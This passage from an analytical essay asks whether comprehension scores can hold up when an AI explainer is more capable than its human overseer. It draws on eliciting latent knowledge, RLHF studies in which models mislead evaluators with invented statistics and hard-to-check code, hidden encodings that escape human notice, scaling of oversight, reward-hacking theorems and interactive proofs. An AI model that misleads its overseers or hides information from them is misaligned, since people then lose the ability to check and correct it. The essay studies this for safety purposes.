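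The existence of such explanations is enough to rule out a useful guarantee. If one gives the engineer a score of 0.95 but real understanding of 0.3, the worst-case error is at least 0.65. A guarantee that the city loses at most twice the worst-case error then allows a loss of at least 1.3, which is more than the city could lose on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the score still works under limited optimization depends on how hard these explanations are to find and how they rank.

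### Scores that depend only on responses

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem that shows why responses may not be enough. In its hypothetical example, an AI system operates a building's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show if the system follows a given plan, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the footage correctly, but the people who watch the footage can't see it.

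The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can label the answers only in cases they fully understand, so developers train the reporter on those and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's model of the world and puts them into human terms. The human simulator uses the plan and the footage to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

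When the labels are all correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training cases. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the data rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator matches 98% of the labels, while the human simulator matches all of them because it copies the mistakes.

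A human simulator asked about the footbridge's sway would work out what a competent engineer would believe after reading the calculation, and answer that the deck is fine. A direct translator that knew about the damping value would say that it isn't. ARC's problem concerns a model's answers rather than a reader's comprehension, but the same difficulty applies to both. If examiners grade against their own beliefs, an explainer that teaches those beliefs scores at least as well as one that teaches the truth.

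The best objection is that developers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its responses. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* supports this objection. The study trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, usually recovered what the model knew even when its answer was wrong.

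Planted errors may be easier to detect than errors that arise in training, though. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a probing method that had recognized bad programs from a model with a planted backdoor almost perfectly (99.3%, where chance is 50%). The method did little better than chance on a model that had become misleading during training without anyone planting the behaviour. Possibly this model had no internal representation of its answers as wrong, so the probe had nothing to find. *Informed oversight*, an article on how to reward an agent whose work is hard to judge, adds that an overseer who reads the agent's thought processes has to understand something about how the agent thinks.

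The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some tried to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a scrambled human simulator that could hide the resemblance and still be simpler than a direct translator. Other proposals rewarded reports that were useful to a second AI, because the truth should be more useful than a guess about human opinion. But the reporter could then encode information in its choice of words, in a way that the second AI would learn to decode and people wouldn't notice. The same risk applies to any comprehension score that uses a language model in place of the engineer.

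These counterexamples describe possible failures, and ARC chose to reject any method with even one plausible failure. In practice, probes may well help. But a probe tests the explainer's honesty directly, so a city that relies on one is admitting that the engineer's answers weren't enough.

### Passing answers with false beliefs

A false belief that matters for the decision implies a wrong answer to at least one question, even if that question is only whether to sign. An examiner can expose the belief by asking that question only if he knows the right answer. If he also believes the false damping value, he will mark the wrong number correct.

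He could get round this by planting a fault in a design himself, letting the explainer describe the design, and seeing whether the engineer notices the fault. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the diamond, in which a trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool the observers and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who thinks of three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and gets a lower score.

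A better reporter could still pass without being honest. It would predict what a person would conclude after checking all hundred vulnerabilities, which would let it catch every attack that a human operator could devise. It would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, even if the predictor modeled it perfectly. Planted faults extend the test from what one engineer would notice to what the best available examiners could invent. This large improvement would probably cover the footbridge, since any specialist in vibration could plant a wrong damping value. The premise is secure only for errors that no examiner would think of.

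Wen and colleagues describe tasks within the reach of ordinary people where an output passed a check but left the evaluator with a false belief. In one example, a program passed every test that its human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full benchmark. An earlier version of the model wrote a program for the same problem that passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. In another example, the model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

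### Whether training finds them

Such texts could exist but be almost impossible to find. The models in *PERSONAJUDGE* struggled to predict individual evaluators, and a misleading explanation has to survive questions the explainer hasn't seen. But training reinforces whatever raises the average score, so the explainer only has to exploit weaknesses that many people share.

The study by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence that this happens. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally optimizes a model against a prediction of human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, they imitated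 human checking with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule was realistic in one respect, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions, some from before training and some from after. The 35 people evaluating answers had three minutes for each one and could read the passage. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed.

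| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because the evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests for the programs.

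Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it, so the model could increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

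They then repeated one of the three experiments, the one that used general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model and its reasoning but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

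That run kept several changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them stopped accuracy from falling. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would have believed the 28% of answers that the improved model still got wrong.

The original researchers told them that the limit on information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. This defence is partly convincing. A grader without the passage is like an engineer who can't check the damping value, and training rewarded persuasion when the grader was in that position. But the model being trained lacked the information too, so it is a poor stand-in for an explainer that knows more than its overseer. The study shows that a small model can produce misleading texts, but it is weak evidence about how often sound training would lead to them.

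### How misleading explanations rank

Honest explanations might score higher because a true account is consistent, while follow-up questions can expose contradictions in a false one. Wen and colleagues saw some of this before training, when evaluators caught a model that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so checking for consistency gave less protection.

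Optimization can make misleading explanations more common even when they score no higher than honest ones. Suppose 10% of an explainer's drafts are honest and pass the test, 0.1% are misleading and pass, and the rest fail. Strong optimization removes the failures. Honest drafts still outnumber misleading ones by 100 to 1, but the misleading share has grown from 0.1% to about 1%. If misleading drafts score 1.0 and honest ones 0.9, penalized training with λ = 50 multiplies the odds of misleading to honest drafts by *e*⁵, or about 148, so roughly 60% of the passing explanations are misleading.

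Which kind scores higher depends on what the grader can check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. Evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated for programs. For questions, however, the model did not learn to explain its answers well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

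Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a reward that adds the overseer's rating of an action to a measure of how informative the explanation is. The two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating, as an honest account of the footbridge's damping would. A comprehension score that gives no credit for approval avoids this conflict, which is an advantage over ordinary feedback.

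Ordinary feedback has caused the problem in practice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research in which people tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs, and optimizing for those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems optimized for user feedback have misled people.

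### Whether failure arrives gradually

The argument speaks of a "sufficiently capable" explainer without saying how capable that is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker, and rated both with the Elo system from chess:

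*probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))*

Each model has a general rating, from a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for its skill in each role. Engels and colleagues propose that the two are related by a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the role at all, and small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until there is nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game.

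If misleading an overseer follows such a curve, tests on explainers from the lower plateau would be falsely reassuring. Once skill starts to rise, the overseer's chance of winning falls smoothly but can fall fast. Suppose attacker and overseer begin with equal skill, and each point of general ability adds one point of attacking skill. The overseer then wins 36% of the time when the attacker has gained 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. If each point of general ability adds three points of attacking skill, the overseer's win rate falls to 9% after a gain of only 133 points in general ability. The upper plateau offers some hope, since an explainer that had reached it would get no better at misleading the overseer as its general ability grew, but there is no guarantee that this plateau is low enough to be safe.

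Two of the games show how much the results depend on the task. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes. Both roles improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In debate, the judge is the overseer and picks one of two answers. Judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed.

At a general gap of 400 points, the fitted curves give the overseer a 13.5% chance of success in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so the 13.5% in Mafia reflects some skill. Both figures are extrapolations, which assume that there is no upper plateau and that the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models where that helps.

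In a third game, attackers hid backdoors in code. Stronger attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models, which complicates the idea that stronger models deceive better.

These results apply only partly to explanation. The games may overstate how well an overseer would do, because the players know they face an opponent and, in debate, a second model has reason to point out errors, whereas an engineer reading a single explanation normally expects help. In other respects the games understate it, because the researchers instructed the attackers to win by deception, while much of what raises a comprehension score also informs the reader. A judge can also pick the right side without understanding why it is right. A human engineer has no chatbot rating, so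 the city can't use the curve to estimate the gap between her and the explainer.

### Keeping the overseer stronger

One could accept most of the argument but deny that the overseer has to be weaker. Developers could give the engineer AI assistants that look up sources, search for flaws and divide a long calculation into steps she can check. An assistant that traced the damping value to a heavier bridge would expose the explanation as misleading, and an honest one would again score higher.

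This may be the most practical defence available, but the protection comes from the overseer's advantage and not from the score, so developers would have to re-establish that advantage every time the explainer improved. If the engineer takes the test with her assistant, the score also measures what the two understand together, and she may sign for a bridge that only the assistant understands. If she takes it alone, she again faces a more capable explainer without help.

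The assistant must also be trustworthy. Even if it is, Christiano and colleagues argue, training a model to predict may take far fewer resources than training one that can also convey what the predictor has learned. They compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the second needs far more resources, developers who have enough only for the first will have a system whose knowledge their assistants can't fully pass on.

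Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that an overseer can struggle to reward an agent correctly even when it is smarter than the agent, because its reward has to be a good estimate of the action's value given what the agent knows. Even a brilliant reviewer of a report on one bridge can't tell that a measurement came from another if the report omits this and she can't look it up.

Developers could also proceed in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Engels and colleagues find that this can help considerably, but every stage has to succeed, and five stages with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance of all succeeding. In their calculations with equal slopes, extra stages stop helping when the attacker has the advantage at equal general ability. Staged oversight therefore works best on tasks that already favour the overseer.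 Protocols in which a weaker checker constrains a stronger party are designed to build that advantage into the rules.

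## What the general proofs of failure show and do not show

Several papers prove general theorems about optimizing imperfect measures, but their assumptions only partly fit comprehension scores. The theorems seem to imply that every imperfect measure must fail under optimization, which would mean that no set of rules could protect the city's quiz. But a score that an explainer could exploit may still be useful.

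### When two measures disagree

The best-known theorem comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

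*proxy value of π > proxy value of π′*

*true value of π < true value of π′*

Switching from π′ to π would improve the proxy but worsen the real result. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that around some policy, every small enough adjustment of the probabilities is also available. By the theorem, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, two non-trivial rewards can then be unhackable only if they are equivalent. If the proxy's ranking differs from the true one at all, even by treating two unequal policies as equal, it must also put some pair in the wrong order.

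Three explanations of the footbridge are enough to see why.

| What the explainer writes | Understanding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Score and understanding both rank A above B and B above C. But an even mixture of A and C has a higher average score than B and a lower average understanding. The same reversal occurs for any mixture of A and C in which A has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and only a score of exactly 0.6 for B would prevent every such reversal. When averages matter, a score has to match the relative distances between explanations as well as their order. In a one-step choice like this, the score therefore has to equal understanding, apart from a change of scale.

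The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum. Suppose one explainer writes A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while another writes A 95% of the time and C otherwise. The first averages 0.93 on the score and 0.96 on understanding, while the second averages 0.95 on both. Choosing the explainer with the higher score is therefore a mistake, but it lowers average understanding by only 0.01.

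### Choosing from a finite list

The theorem relies on probabilities that can vary continuously. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to it. If the list contains only A, B and C, a pass/fail quiz that only A passes is such a proxy. It doesn't distinguish B from C, but it never ranks two explanations in the wrong order.

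*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem. The original statement required only two policies that behave differently. The proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line. A list of A, C and their even mixture breaks this condition. The mixture's value is always halfway between the other two, so any score ranks the three in one order, in the opposite order or as equal. A proxy therefore cannot make two of them equal without making all three equal. The paper calls the correction minor, since most lists meet the condition easily.

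In the finite case, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the city's own quiz may not be one. If a misleading text scores 1.0 and an honest one scores 0.9, the quiz is hackable even when those are the only two texts available.

Best-of-n selection picks from a finite list, whereas reinforcement learning changes an explainer's probabilities continuously. The theorem for open sets still doesn't strictly apply to a particular neural network, because the network has vastly fewer weights than there are possible texts. The policies it can reach are therefore a thin slice of all conceivable policies and contain no open set. For infinite sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. A real comprehension score is still very likely hackable, because there is no reason to expect it to avoid every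 reversal.

### Hackable scores that still work

In the example with three explanations, A is the best explanation and also scores highest, so an explainer that maximized this hackable score would produce full understanding. The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere, but not whether an optimizer would reach it or how much understanding would be lost if it did. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

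Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimization does harm in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent must cross. They mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one in varying proportions and optimized the blend, collecting 30,400 data points. By the theorem for open sets, any blend that ranked policies even slightly differently from the true reward was hackable. Yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

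They explain this geometrically, treating the possible policies as the points of a solid with flat faces and each reward as a direction in which the optimizer tries to move. Inside the solid, following the proxy also brings some progress in the direction of the true reward, provided the two directions are less than a right angle apart. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which may undo some of that progress. The chance of this depends on the angle between the rewards. The 19.3% figure reflects the environments and random errors that the researchers chose, so the city can't use it to estimate how likely its own quiz is to fail.

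Some errors even make training work better. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a strength that determines its probability, and training changes that strength at the rate

*probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)*

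Suppose the explainer starts by writing A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. If developers could train it on understanding itself, the average reward would be 0.46. The strength of A would grow at 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054, and that of B at 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.084. Training would therefore favour B at first because B is common, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can get stuck near such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. With the flawed score, the average is 0.28, so A grows at 0.072 and B at only 0.012. The low mark for B, which makes this score hackable, also steers training towards A.

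These proofs cover simplified policies and exact calculations of the training signal. Shang and colleagues also describe harmful errors, including the familiar case of a bad output receiving a high reward. So counting errors, or proving that at least one exists, isn't enough to predict what training will do.

### Effort moves to what the test measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is unavoidable whenever evaluation is finite. They start from five axioms:

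- Quality has several dimensions, N in total.
- The evaluation reduces them to a smaller number, K.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's total effort is limited.
- When an agent combines tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because tools interact.

The main result uses the first four. Each dimension improves with effort, with diminishing returns, and the agent behaves as if it gave the dimensions these weights:

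*measured dimension: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight*

*unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × true weight*

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The evaluation adds no weight to dimensions it does not measure. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never receive more effort than is ideal, and typically receive less, so overall quality is lower than the same effort could have achieved.

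Suppose the explainer can spend 100 units of effort on two topics, the girders, which the quiz covers, and the damping, which it doesn't. All true and reward weights are 1, and the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for the girders and 0.5 for the damping, so the explainer splits its effort 80 to 20 and total quality falls 5% to 13.4. As λ approaches 1, the damping gets almost nothing and the total approaches 10, which is 29% below the ideal.

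So the result guarantees some loss, but that loss could be small. The city might still find it unacceptable, because adding the two qualities lets a good account of the girders make up for a missing account of the damping, and an engineer deciding whether to sign needs both.

Greater capability doesn't worsen the distortion in this model. With 400 units and λ = 0.5, the explainer spends 80 on the damping, more than the 50 that an ideal explainer with 100 units would spend. However, the scarce resource may be the engineer's reading time, which doesn't grow when the explainer improves.

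### An older result about teachers and builders

Wang and Huang acknowledge that their main result is an instance of a result in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how employers should pay people whose work has several parts. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating, which corresponds to an explainer raising its score by leakage.

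They prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when good measurements of performance exist. In their example, a builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which she can't. The job is worthless to her without care and courtesy. The builder will do some work without any incentive, and finds time spent on either part equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does best to offer none.

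For an explainer, the closest equivalent is to leave the comprehension score out of training and rely on the base model's existing tendency to address the damping. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A city could similarly use a separate system, which it doesn't reward for quiz scores, to look for problems that the quiz omits.

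Their model also covers cases in which rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one. With two tasks and no measurement noise, the best reward rate for the measured task is

*B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂*

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes extra work on the other harder, and C₂₂ measures how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task gets harder. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best rate is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best rate rises to 1.5. An explainer that has to set out the whole load calculation to teach the girders might then find the damping value easier to explain. Wang and Huang's model leaves out this kind of help, although they accept that it would reduce the distortion.

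### Whether a test must leave something out

Most of Wang and Huang's axioms fit comprehension tests. Understanding a bridge has many parts, training changes what an explainer writes, and both the explainer's effort and the engineer's attention are limited. It is less clear that their assumption about evaluation fits.

The axiom requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are dimensions of quality, but the proof makes the stronger assumption that some dimensions have no effect on the reward. A single number can depend on every dimension. In the example with girders and damping, if the exam mark equalled total quality, an explainer that maximized the mark would choose the ideal split. Wang and Huang count any single score as one dimension (K = 1) and conclude that it leaves almost all of quality uncontrolled. This doesn't follow, because using a single score doesn't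 imply that any dimension is unmeasured.

A short exam doesn't imply it either. Suppose a bridge involves ten equally important topics, and the city picks three at random for the exam after the explainer has finished writing. Each topic has a 30% chance of being tested, so each affects the expected score equally, and the explainer has no reason to neglect any of them.

Random checks also weaken the argument about tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 20 tools create at least 210 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools, from 40 dimensions to 200, would cover at most 19% of the dimensions with 20 tools and 4% with 100. But if examiners choose at random which interactions to check, every interaction can affect the expected score, even though each evaluation checks only some of them.

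Random selection works only for questions that somebody can write and mark correctly. The city doesn't know that the damping value came from a heavier bridge, so its pool of questions either omits the point or has the wrong answer in the key. The assumption that some dimensions go unmeasured is therefore plausible when the explainer knows more than the examiners. Those dimensions go unmeasured because of what the examiners don't know, so a longer exam by the same examiners wouldn't help.

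### Proofs and conjectures about capability

Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to undermine the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They argue that as capability grows, further effort on ordinary work gains the agent less and manipulation gains it more, so beyond some threshold the agent would divert effort to manipulation. The argument assumes that evaluation never covers more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. A full proof would also need to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability, which they haven't done.

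Evidence from programming is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far coding agents' results on visible tests overstated the real quality of their software. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. The study does not support the idea that every gain in capability makes a measure less reliable, though measures could become less reliable above some level of capability that these models had not reached.

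Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do prove a result in which capability causes the harm. They consider a highly capable agent that optimizes a proxy based only on outcomes, and ask how much information about the true goal the proxy must contain to keep the result above a safety threshold v. Their answer is

*bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]*

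The baseline b reflects how well the agent would do if it optimized an arbitrary target. For any single outcome, p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with a probability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the goal. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitively large in realistic environments.

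The theorem assumes that each outcome's true value is independent of every other's. For explanations, this would mean that we could not use how well a text teaches to predict how well it would teach with one comma moved. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value but still requires the groups to be independent of each other. The size of the requirement also depends on what counts as an outcome. An explainer can write any text it chooses, so if the outcome is the explanation, p is 1 and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. The requirement is large only if the outcome includes everything that follows, such as the engineer's decision and what happens to the bridge. The result is therefore a more serious warning about systems that act freely in the world than about an explainer that writes one text for a test.

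### A limit on what the city can lose

Exploitable scores can still be useful if their errors are small enough. If the worst-case error is d, the city loses at most 2d of understanding by trusting the score. To prove this, write S for the score and U for understanding, and let x be the explanation with the highest score and y the one that produces the most understanding. Then

*U(x) ≥ S(x) − d ≥ S(y) − d*

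*S(y) − d ≥ U(y) − 2d*

The middle step in the first line holds because x has the highest score, and the other steps use the limit on the error. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning system with memory, proves the same bound for choosing actions by their estimated value.

The bound can't be improved in general. With d = 0.1, an explanation that produces understanding of 0.8 might score 0.7, and one that produces 0.6 might also score 0.7. If the city breaks the tie the wrong way, it loses 0.2. But a clear winner is safer. For any two explanations, adding up the errors as *Imperfect World Models* does gives

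*(S(x) − S(y)) + (U(y) − U(x)) ≤ 2d*

If x leads y by more than 2d on the score, x must therefore produce more understanding.

In the example with A, B and C, d is 0.3 because the score underrates B by that much. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.6, although choosing the highest-scoring explanation loses nothing. A large d doesn't prove that the score will fail, but it can make the guarantee empty. For example, a test that gives everybody 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the bound allows a loss as large as the entire scale.

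Overstating understanding has different consequences from understating it. Suppose a strict test never overstates understanding by more than 0.05 but sometimes understates it by 0.6. The city could then reject the best explanation available and choose one that produces up to 0.65 less understanding. But an engineer who scores 0.9 still has real understanding of at least 0.85, so a limit on overstatement is enough for deciding whether she is ready to sign.

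The explainer's capability doesn't appear in the proof, and the tail of the error distribution no longer matters, because no error exceeds d. Capability can still affect d, because a stronger explainer may be able to write texts that a weaker one couldn't, and d must bound the error on those too. Whether a comprehension score can withstand optimization by a more capable explainer therefore depends on whether a weaker overseer can establish a small worst-case error over everything that explainer could write.

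### Why past accuracy isn't enough

Average accuracy on past explanations doesn't establish such a limit, because a random sample of drafts can miss a rare defect that heavy optimization then makes common.

A short calculation shows how a small average can hide a large error. Suppose one kind of explanation makes up a fraction 1/k of the drafts, the score is wrong by d on that kind, and it is exactly right on all the others. The average squared error, ε, is then d²/k, so

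*d = √(kε)*

If ε is 0.0001, a typical error of 0.01, the hidden error could be 0.1 on one draft in 100, or 1, the whole scale, on one draft in 10,000. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learning method can rule out a loss of this order from average accuracy alone. Every method incurs such a loss under some true reward, and k measures how poorly the data cover the outputs that matter. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a measure of error that gives more weight to large errors as a parameter increases, until only the worst one counts. Heavier optimization similarly makes the average less informative and the worst case more important.

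Since the city can't check every possible text, a worst-case limit has to come from how the test works. *Imperfect World Models* derives one for plans made with an imperfect model of the world. If the model's next-step predictions are within δ of the truth in total variation distance in every situation, then over an effective horizon of ten steps the estimated value of any plan is off by at most about 100δ. This holds however cunning the plan is, but it depends on the one-step limit holding at every step. Testing the engineer's predictions on designs drawn after the explanation was finished gave a similar guarantee, because the explainer could no longer react to the draw. That guarantee covered her ability to predict the system. A guarantee about her understanding of the bridge would also need a way to establish the right answers when the explainer knows them and the examiners don't.

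## Tests by which a weaker checker can bind a stronger party

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how somebody can check an answer that they could never have worked out. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier uses partly random tests to decide whether to accept it. Completeness is the probability that the verifier reaches the right conclusion when the prover tries to help. Soundness is the probability that the verifier avoids a wrong conclusion when the prover tries to mislead it. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) gives the usual standard, which is that both must be at least 2/3. A verifier that repeats such a procedure 101 times and goes with the majority will be wrong less than 0.4% of the time.

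### A check that the prover can't prepare for

Freivalds' check, a test for matrix multiplication, shows how this can work. A matrix is a table of numbers, and engineering software describes a bridge with very large ones. Suppose the explainer claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where

*A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)*

*B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2)*

*C has rows (4, 4) and (10, 9)*

The 9 should be an 8. To test the claim without multiplying A by B, the engineer flips two coins and writes down a 0 or a 1 for each. If she gets (1, 1), she multiplies B by it to get (2, 3), then multiplies A by that to get (8, 18). But multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (8, 19), so she rejects the claim. If she gets (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and she misses the error. She catches it whenever the second coin gives a 1, which is half the time.

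The same limit holds for tables of any size. Take any wrong entry in C, and fix every coin flip except the one that multiplies it. Changing that flip from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the results can agree for at most one of the two values. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and 20 checks with probability less than one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while 20 checks take at most 60 million.

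This calculation doesn't depend on the prover's ability. The prover may know everything and search through every possible table, but it has to commit to C before the engineer flips her coins. If it could foresee the flips, it would put its error where it would be multiplied by zero and go undetected. The check therefore works however much more the prover knows or can search, as long as the flips are random and the prover can't predict them.

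The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this far beyond matrices. As Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) recount in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The computer might need an extremely long time, but the verifier needs only polynomial time.

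Neither this theorem nor Freivalds' check assumes that any problem is hard to solve, so a faster algorithm could not invalidate them. If someone found a fast method for all these questions, the verifier would no longer need the prover. Interactive arguments are weaker because they protect only against provers limited to polynomial time. Their security usually depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, so they are less suitable against an explainer of unknown ability.

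Even an unconditional guarantee covers only the claim that the verifier tested. Freivalds' check can show that C is the product of A and B, but not where the numbers in A came from. If A contains a damping value from a different, heavier bridge and the explainer multiplies correctly, the result will pass every time.

### When the checker is a person

An ideal verifier never makes a mistake, but an engineer does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when she carries it out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

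*1 − c × (1 − q)*

In their example, the reviewer makes five Freivalds checks, each done correctly about 99% of the time. She accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the tables directly would be an exact test, but it takes more concentration. They assume she would do it correctly 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time. These reliabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in people.

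The capability gap can matter again here, because the checker's reliability, c, has to hold however the explainer behaves. A capable explainer could give accurate answers in a form that makes the check confusing. If this lowered c to 50%, a false product could pass five checks up to 24% of the time.

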